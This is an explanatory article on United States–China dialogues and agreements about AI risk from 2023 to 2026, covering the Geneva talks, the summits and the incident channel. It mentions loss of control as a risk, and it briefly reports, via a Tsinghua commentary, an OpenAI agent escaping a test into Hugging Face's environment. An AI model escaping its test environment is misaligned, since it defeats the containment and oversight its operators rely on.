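# United States–China talks and agreements on AI risk

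## What the two governments can agree on, and who speaks for them

Since 2024 the governments of the United States and China have held occasional talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but did not meet on the subject again for more than two years. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and agreed in principle to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Beijing calls the forum the AI Dialogue, while Washington calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

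These two countries matter most because their companies build the leading models. The strongest models open to the public are American, and the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The gap between them is small. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

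American officials describe a wider gap. Trump told Fox News in May 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Neither offered a measurement. The published estimates cover only released models, so the gap between the two countries' laboratories could be larger or smaller than three months.

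On any of these figures, a safeguard that only one country adopts will work for a limited time. If American companies hold back a dangerous capability, a Chinese company may well offer it worldwide within a year, so an American government that wants the safeguard to last has to talk to Beijing. A Chinese government worried about American models has the same reason to talk to Washington.

### Four kinds of risk

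"AI risk" covers several dangers, and the two governments' interests line up differently on each.

The two governments' interests overlap most on misuse by private actors, meaning criminals or terrorists who use AI to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. A speaker in a text from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing warned that small groups or even individuals could gain capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the worry grew in both capitals after the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, which showed unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Neither state gains if such tools reach a criminal gang. Cyber misuse is still an awkward subject for talks, because Washington accuses Beijing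 of hacking American infrastructure, and an honest discussion of how AI helps attackers would touch on both states' own cyber operations.

A military accident can happen without ill will. If an AI system that helps run a radar, a drone or a cyber operation malfunctions, the other side may mistake the result for an attack and respond. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Tsinghua expert who fears this misreading. Both governments want to avoid a war that neither chose, but each also wants to hide what its military systems can do, which limits how much they can explain to each other beforehand.

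Officials on both sides now speak, at least in general terms, about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November 2026 that the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's national cybersecurity standards committee lists loss of control among the dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025. Testing is harder to agree on. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society's analysis of the agencies on both sides, reports that Chinese researchers argue nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, and that Washington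 can easily interpret this as a request for sensitive American technology.

The race itself is another source of harm. A company or government that fears falling behind has a reason to test less and release sooner, and so does its rival. Reducing this risk would require both governments to give up speed, which they value. Trump told Fox News that it is "a little hard" to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Bessent has since tried to separate guardrails from competition. He argued in November that American laboratories must hold their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that an understanding about military AI had nothing to do with that competition. If this is the settled American position, the talks can address misuse and accidents without addressing the race.

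### From readouts to treaties

Governments can record an agreement in several ways, some of which make the promise harder to deny or abandon later.

The weakest form of agreement is a pair of parallel readouts, in which each government publishes its own account of a meeting. A readout binds nobody, because the other government has not signed it. Sometimes the two accounts match so closely that officials must have negotiated them. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House wrote that the next AI exchange "will occur by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote that it "will occur in November 2026". Apart from that difference and the Americans' use of "SI" for "AI", the sentences were nearly the same.

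Two months later, the two governments' accounts diverged. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If a Chinese weapon acted without a human decision, Beijing could reply that its published account contains no promise to prevent this. When each government publishes its own account, outsiders can hardly detect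 a breach because they see only two conflicting versions.

In a joint statement, both governments sign the same wording, so neither can rely on its own version. The statement has no legal force and often records a shared opinion ("both sides recognise...") without saying what either government will do. If one government acts against the text, the other can embarrass it by quoting the text back. The 2024 Geneva meeting did not produce a joint statement.

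A standing dialogue commits officials to meet at regular intervals, so its failure is easy to see. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the promised round of the 2026 dialogue as still to come on 17 November, and Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen summit two days later mentions no session. Some dialogues between the two countries have lasted. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such forums survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides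 benefit in practice.

A communication channel requires each government to keep a line open, staff it with someone who can reach the leadership, and use it when something goes wrong. Diplomats class it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that makes one side less likely to misread the other but doesn't limit anybody's weapons. If one government fails to use the line and the other learns of a serious incident from the news or its spies, that is a breach only if the two have agreed which incidents require a warning. EconoTimes found nothing in their public statements about who would staff the AI channel or what should follow an alert.

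In a political agreement, leaders promise each other to behave in a certain way without submitting the promise for ratification. The 2015 US–China understanding on commercial hacking was one example. Such an agreement binds the leaders who made it, and their successors only as far as they choose to honour it. The injured side usually has to detect a violation with its own intelligence services and then decide how much of the evidence to reveal. The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is close to a political agreement, although it does not require either government to take any steps.

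A treaty binds a state under international law even after the people who signed it leave office, unless a later government withdraws. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must consent to a treaty, and in China the Standing Committee of the national legislature ratifies it. Arms-control treaties often say how each party may check on the other, by inspections, exchanges of data or satellite counts of missiles. Inspectors would have less to count with AI, because a model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and its abilities change with each update. According to the Asia Society analysis, the two countries are likely to spend at least one to two years working towards a looser arrangement rather than a single arms-control treaty. It would combine technical exchanges on testing, high-level political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures that start with risks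 both sides already acknowledge.

A stronger form of agreement does not by itself make anyone safer. For example, a hotline that officials answer may help more in a crisis than a treaty that can't be verified.

### Who sits at the table

Each of these instruments needs an official with the authority to deliver it, and both governments have changed which officials handle AI risk.

The American delegation in Geneva came from the National Security Council (the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy) and the State Department, which sent its acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation through its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with Washington, rather than through its separate arms control department. The science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and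 the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) played supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, as it had with climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on security risks.

By 2026 economic officials had taken over the AI talks. On 24 September, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the two sides, had held a first dialogue on AI as part of the trade consultations in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (roughly, "Ministry of Commerce: China and the US hold first dialogue on AI"). The same round also covered reciprocal tariff cuts and a new trade board. Both men have influence with their presidents, which the Geneva delegates largely lacked. But because AI and tariffs are now negotiated together, either side can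 hold up progress on one to gain something on the other.

Bessent's department has little history with AI, and his small staff is likely to be stretched, according to the Asia Society analysis. The technical knowledge is in the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with the leading companies but cannot stop a release. The Commerce Department also runs the export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing objected to those controls in Geneva. So the Americans best able to compare testing methods with Chinese colleagues work for a department that China regards as an opponent.

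On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry can speak about principles but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct other agencies. The Ministry of Commerce can bargain with its own export controls, though the planning agency can intervene on strategic technology. That agency focuses more on data centres and industrial policy than on model safety. China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes, and although several of its members test models, the network itself does not.

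The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand the models are not the people who can commit the government. It blames the gap for the end of the Geneva channel. That explanation relies heavily on staffing, given that the White House also changed hands, but the gap does help explain why presidents can endorse a dialogue with little result.

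The choice of agency also determines much of the agenda. Arms-control officials would raise escalation and verification. Cyber officials would raise hacking, and could easily neglect biological weapons or loss of control. Trade negotiators bring up tariffs and chips, and have no authority over the military. The Chinese military has its own chain of command, which neither the Foreign Ministry nor the Ministry of Commerce can direct, so until defence officials join the talks, a promise about AI in weapons depends on Xi and Trump personally. For now, military issues are handled on a separate track. In September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

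All of these are Track 1 talks, between governments. In Track 2 talks, private experts and former officials meet, usually off the record, and can discuss ideas that serving officials could not raise. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of one such series. Its eighth meeting, held in Beijing in October 2025, brought together people from universities, think tanks and industry. Despite its name, the agreement binds no government. Track 2 could supply some of the technical knowledge that the official delegations lack. The Asia Society analysis describes the Chinese organisation Concordia AI as the most active link between the two countries' safety researchers. It also says that American officials have so far not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

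### Main events, November 2023 to December 2026

Meetings between the presidents have set the schedule for the talks. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 (Bull, 2026, *Trump will host China's Xi Jingping next week*). Three meetings followed in 2026. One was the White House summit on 24 September (ChinaFile, 2026, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*).

| Date | Event | Source |
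|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet near San Francisco and agree to government talks on AI | Geopolitechs |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first intergovernmental AI dialogue in Geneva | Geopolitechs |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Asia Society |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan | Bull |
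| April 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos | Chow |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an AI dialogue | Chow |
| 19 May 2026 | China's Foreign Ministry confirms the plan in public | Geopolitechs |
| September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI during trade talks in New York | Wallstreetcn |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump hosts Xi at the White House | ChinaFile |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments announce the AI dialogue and the incident channel | *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* |
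| 10 November 2026 | Bessent sets out American aims for the dialogue in New York | *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips | AsiaOne |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Xinhua |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions (US account only) | AsiaOne |
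| Mid-December 2026 | Expected meeting of Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami | AsiaOne |

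## The Geneva dialogue of May 2024: how it was arranged, what was said and why it stopped

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They signed no text, so the agreement consists of what each government published afterwards. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need for government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". In a sentence that does not mention risk or safety, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among areas for more dialogue and cooperation, next to a working group on illegal drugs.

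Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, briefed reporters on the summit's results the same day. *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes Reached* (2023), the ministry's published account, lists the AI talks under global governance, along with climate change, and puts military contacts and drug enforcement under a separate heading for security. American officials could therefore prepare for a meeting about the dangers of the most powerful models, while Chinese officials had reason to expect a broader one about how the world should govern AI.

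The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the AI result as "a modest deliverable" and found the Chinese wording vaguer than the American. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives the talks could become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances". Xi had already complained to Biden at Woodside that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Biden replied that the United States would keep stopping others from using its advanced technology against it.

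Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, later said that Xi and Wang had seemed convinced in private that AI required some cooperation. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that they authorised the effort but felt far less urgency than the Americans and expected "a longer-term process that would play out over time".

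Arranging the meeting took six months. Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024 and discussed next steps towards a dialogue in the spring, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). This time the Chinese wording was firmer. The Foreign Ministry wrote in *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two sides agreed to hold the "first meeting" of a dialogue "mechanism" that spring, which implied that more meetings would follow. Wang also complained that countries should not use national security as a reason to hold back another country's development. He and Sullivan agreed to keep discussing the boundary between security and ordinary economic activity, so the argument over technology controls ran alongside the preparations for AI talks from the start.

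Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Xi in Beijing on 26 April and announced afterwards that the talks would take place "in the coming weeks" (Washington Examiner, *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'*).

On 10 May, the Friday before the meeting, American officials told journalists that the talks would be an exchange of views on technical risks, without "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". The officials said that military uses of AI would come up, but would not say whether nuclear weapons had priority. Martina and Hunnicutt, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, reported that the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would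 decide to use nuclear weapons. The Americans did not plan a joint statement, according to Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week*.

Each government then announced its own agenda. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) limited the subject to how each country understood and dealt with the risks of advanced AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item could cover chips, which the Americans had just said they would not negotiate over.

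### The meeting of 14 May

The delegations talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included officials from both their institutions and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the technical ministries and agencies, and from the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which runs China's foreign policy and whose office Wang Yi directs.

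Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces among its delegates. That limited what the two sides could settle about military AI, even though the Americans had put it on the agenda. A later article in China-US Focus suggested that future rounds might include defence departments and more senior officials.

Both sides described their approach to AI risk and their work on it. In the White House readout of 15 May, the Americans stressed that AI systems had to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" before rich and poor countries could benefit from them, and wanted to keep building international agreement on that basis. The Chinese delegates said their country puts people first and wants AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). They wanted the United Nations to be the "main channel"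 for governing AI, and offered to work with the United States and others on widely accepted standards. The choice of forum matters because China can gather support from developing countries at the UN, whereas Washington does much of its work on AI safety with allies.

Each government also published a complaint. The Americans had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", and the Chinese had objected to what CGTN's report calls American "restrictions and repression" against their country over AI. The American readout doesn't define "misuse". Geopolitechs took it to refer to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suggested that the White House was partly addressing American voters in an election year. The officials who briefed journalists before the meeting had said more broadly that China's rapid use of AI across civilian, military and security bodies often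 undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

The two accounts overlap very little. Both call the discussion constructive and say that the sides exchanged views on risk. Only the Chinese account records shared conclusions, namely that AI brings both opportunities and risks and that the two governments would carry out what their presidents had agreed near San Francisco. The Americans wrote that they had affirmed the need for open lines of communication, but did not attribute that view to the Chinese. Neither side announced a date for another meeting. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese readout, judged that the meeting had produced "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

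The readouts may omit the most useful part of the talks. The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer, but neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account. Six months later, Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in Lima. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the aisafetychina newsletter, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing that statement. The timing is consistent with this, but the State Department had been asking for such a commitment before the Geneva meeting.

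Four people who attended later gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account than either readout. They said the American delegation had arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. By their account, the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper did not identify the four, and Chinese participants may remember the meeting differently. The "high hopes" are also hard to reconcile with the briefing of 10 May, when American officials promised only an exchange of views, though they may have been lowering public expectations while privately hoping for more. The Chinese readout supports the four attendees on the main point, since it included Beijing's objection to American restrictions.

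### Support for each other's UN resolutions

The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where neither had to give anything up. On 21 March 2024, nearly two months before Geneva, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution drafted by the United States, *Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems for Sustainable Development*. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution, which does not cover military systems, encourages countries to develop safeguards for AI and to help poorer countries benefit from it.

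On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft, again without a vote. *Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* calls for help for developing countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

Much of what the delegations said in Geneva was close to the text of two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Americans spoke about trustworthy AI for sustainable development, repeating language from a resolution that China had co-sponsored in March. The Chinese call for a leading UN role was consistent with the draft that Beijing would bring to the Assembly in July. So the two governments could already endorse the same general principles before the meeting. But the resolutions were not binding, and neither required the two countries to tell each other about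 accidents, compare test results or restrict weapons. A bilateral dialogue could have added something on those subjects.

### Why no second round followed before January 2025

Neither government cancelled the dialogue, but the officials had not met again by the time Biden left office on 20 January 2025, eight months after Geneva. At the end of a three-day visit to Beijing in late August 2024, Sullivan said that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). The Chinese readout went a little further and recorded an agreement to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. But Beijing promised the round only "at an appropriate time", as Asia News Network reported in *US, China agree to expand military talks,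 continue AI cooperation*.

One explanation is that the two governments sent the wrong people. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. According to the Asia Society analysis, however, generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel on the American side too, and technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva.

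The published lists of participants don't settle this. Chhabra and Center both held technology posts, but neither came from an organisation that tests models. A diplomat led China's delegation, but it also included the ministries and the regulator that deal with the country's AI companies. Singer's claim about what each side wanted is better supported, because it matches both the Chinese readout and the memories of the four attendees. Still, governments can correct a poor match of delegations before the next meeting, so the mismatch better explains why the first round went badly than why there was no second.

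Sullivan puts more weight on Chinese attitudes. He says Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thinks Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. He believes this made warnings about loss of control seem abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. If he is right, the Chinese delegates may have called the danger theoretical partly to make it easier to move on to chips. Either way, they had little reason to return soon for another discussion of extreme risks.

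The dispute over chips is the best documented. Washington had revised its chip export rules several times in the 18 months before Geneva. China objected to American restrictions at Woodside, in Geneva and in Beijing in August, but Sullivan did not change his position. On the flight to Beijing he told a reporter that the curbs were working overall, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024), and in the meetings he defended them as targeted measures. In Lima in November, Xi raised the controls in his opening remarks, Sullivan said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Singer adds that the United States had rejected a "chips for safety" deal that year, which would have loosened export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments.

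Yet Xi complained about export controls both at the 2023 meeting where he agreed to start the AI talks and at the 2024 meeting where he approved the nuclear statement. The dispute clearly did not stop China from making agreements, but it probably made another round of talks less attractive. Chinese officials knew that the Americans would not discuss export controls, the subject China cared about most, and the Americans knew that the Chinese would spend much of the time on them.

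People also point to the American election, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial. A week after Geneva, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. A Chinese official who thought the same would have had reason to wait for the result before putting effort into a new forum. Sullivan said in August that he had not discussed the election with Xi, Wang or the general he met. When a reporter asked whether the Chinese seemed nervous about a change of administration, he answered only that both sides regarded elections and transitions as "sensitive periods", which is compatible with a decision to wait but isn't evidence of it. Other business also continued despite the election. The two sides agreed in August to a call between military commanders, and Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement eleven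 days after Trump had won.

These explanations fit together reasonably well. Beijing was willing to hold another round but saw no urgency in it, and Washington would not offer anything on chips that might have made it more urgent. The officials' recollections support both points. The approaching election may also have made it easy to put off a meeting that was to take place "at an appropriate time", but this is a guess, because neither Sullivan nor Remler told the Los Angeles Times why the two sides set no date that autumn.

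The change of government matters more for what happened after January 2025. According to the Asia Society analysis, the State Department's envoy post disappeared in the transition along with the Geneva channel. Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team that they "should really pick up that dialogue", but recalls that they took a more hands-off view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested in it". A year after leaving office, he argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither country should race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers.

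## How AI returned to the agenda under the second Trump administration

The Trump administration did not resume the Geneva dialogue for more than a year. On 7 May 2026, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump’s Meeting With Xi* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that official AI talks with China, if they happened, would be the first of Trump's second term. The talks took place in New York on 20 September 2026, twenty months after the inauguration. Trade negotiators led them, instead of the diplomats and security officials who had gone to Geneva.

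### The gap in 2025 and the Busan meeting

In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that competition with China was "fierce" and that the Chinese were trying to get around American restrictions. An official focused mainly on winning that competition has little reason to seek talks about shared dangers, and the two countries held no official AI talks that year.

AI came up briefly when Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Xi listed it among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. Governments can often cooperate on such problems without settling their larger disputes, so Xi seems to have been offering AI as a fairly uncontroversial subject. His reported remarks do not include a proposal for a meeting on AI.

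The White House's account of the Busan meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), is about trade. It lists Chinese commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths, end retaliation against American semiconductor companies and open China's market. It includes no commitment on AI risk and no reply from Trump to Xi's suggestion.

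### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Seven months later, Washington was more interested. Shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing in mid-May, the two governments were considering official AI talks amid worries about a new arms race, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mitchell cites. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the administration wanted to use the summit "to open up a conversation" and that the two countries should establish a channel of communication, though its form and level of formality were "yet to be determined". The newspaper's article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, linked Washington's increased interest to Anthropic's Mythos model.

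Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start talks on AI but signed nothing on the subject. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the presidents had held constructive discussions and would launch a government-to-government dialogue, according to Geopolitechs. He said the two countries should work together on the "development and governance" of AI so that it served human progress. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima described the agreement more narrowly, as one to discuss "safety protocols". The two governments' descriptions of their 2023 Woodside agreement had differed in a similar way, and the difference persisted in Geneva.

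Washington put less in writing about AI talks than it had in 2023, when the White House published a sentence on them after the Woodside summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, presents the Beijing summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Geopolitechs noted after Guo's briefing that the White House had not formally announced the AI dialogue, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent had more or less confirmed it in television interviews.

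The fact sheet helped the talks indirectly by announcing that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. The visit gave officials who wanted results on AI a deadline.

### Preparing an agenda

By July, Bessent was set to lead the American delegation, but the two governments had not yet settled the dates, the other participants or the subjects, according to five people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters (Quartz, 2026). The sources expected the talks to take place shortly before Xi's visit. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), also drawing on Reuters, reported that the talks were meant to cover the risks of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and tensions from the race to build them.

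In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two sides to exchange technical best practices rather than negotiate. The exchanges would cover a few shared problems, such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Because of what had gone wrong in Geneva, they also wanted each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. Bessent was senior enough to fit this advice, but choosing him made the rest of it harder to follow because he was already bargaining with China over trade.

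A commentary from Tsinghua CISS complained that China had set out neither a clear agenda nor specific objectives, so US proposals were shaping much of the discussion. As a practical reason for the governments to talk regularly, it cited a reported incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped during a test into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither government had planned for such an accident when their delegations met in Geneva.

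On 16 September, a few days before the talks, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The two presidents had already agreed to the dialogue four months earlier.

### The New York talks of 20 September

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the exchanges over the whole round as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

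On 24 September, Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesman He Yadong said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two governments had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva, so the ministry was claiming only that this was the first within the trade consultations.

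He Yadong gave details of the economic agenda, including an extension of arrangements that the two teams had made in Kuala Lumpur, but on AI he reported only that the dialogue had taken place. He added that China would stay in close contact with the Americans on follow-up work through the same trade mechanism. According to an American report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel. The presidents announced that channel less than a week later, giving the New York talks a concrete result that the Geneva talks had lacked at the time.

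### What changed in the trade channel

The Geneva meeting had taken six months to arrange, and afterwards no official was responsible for organising another. Bessent and He Lifeng have to meet regularly to manage tariffs and protect the trade truce, so they can raise AI without first negotiating over whether to hold a meeting.

That arrangement also makes the AI talks depend on the trade relationship. The truce expires in January 2027. If it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI warnings would also be fighting over tariffs, perhaps when the two countries most needed to warn each other. Separate diplomatic talks could more easily continue through a trade war. But the Geneva dialogue, which was separate from trade, lapsed even without such a collapse.

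Technology disputes fit more naturally into the new setting. In Geneva, Chinese delegates complained about export controls, which the Americans had ruled out negotiating. He Lifeng had already raised recent American trade curbs with Bessent in a July video call, according to Global Times, and could do so again without taking up time set aside for AI risk. But the new setting also lets either side more easily withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on chips.

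Outsiders also learn less than they did after Geneva, when each government described what it had told the other and published its main complaint. After New York, the Commerce Ministry's briefing covered AI in barely more than a sentence. Some discretion may help officials talk frankly about dangerous models, but it leaves researchers and companies unable to judge whether the two sides discussed anything technical.

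China's Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue in May and answered questions about AI before the Shenzhen summit in November. Diplomats therefore still set out the country's principles in public, while economic officials negotiate.

### Two official texts from Xi's state visit

Trump played down the talks before Xi reached the White House on 24 September. He wrote that morning that superintelligence would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position. Bloomberg took the post to mean that he expected no moves towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* attributes Trump's reluctance to his wish to preserve the American lead.

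Xi said publicly that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI developed "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that Xi, unlike Trump, was somewhat open to setting boundaries. It also noted that the two presidents had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The White House published its account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September. Chinese state media announced the AI agreement about six hours later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full Chinese list in English as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the State Council also published the list. AI is the seventh item, between drug enforcement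 and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

| | American fact sheet, 25 September | Chinese list, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

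The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Xi may have accepted only that the Americans would use their own term, or the White House may have overstated what he said. The difference could matter a little in practice, because specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the Chinese wording has no such limit. However, the White House uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same technology.

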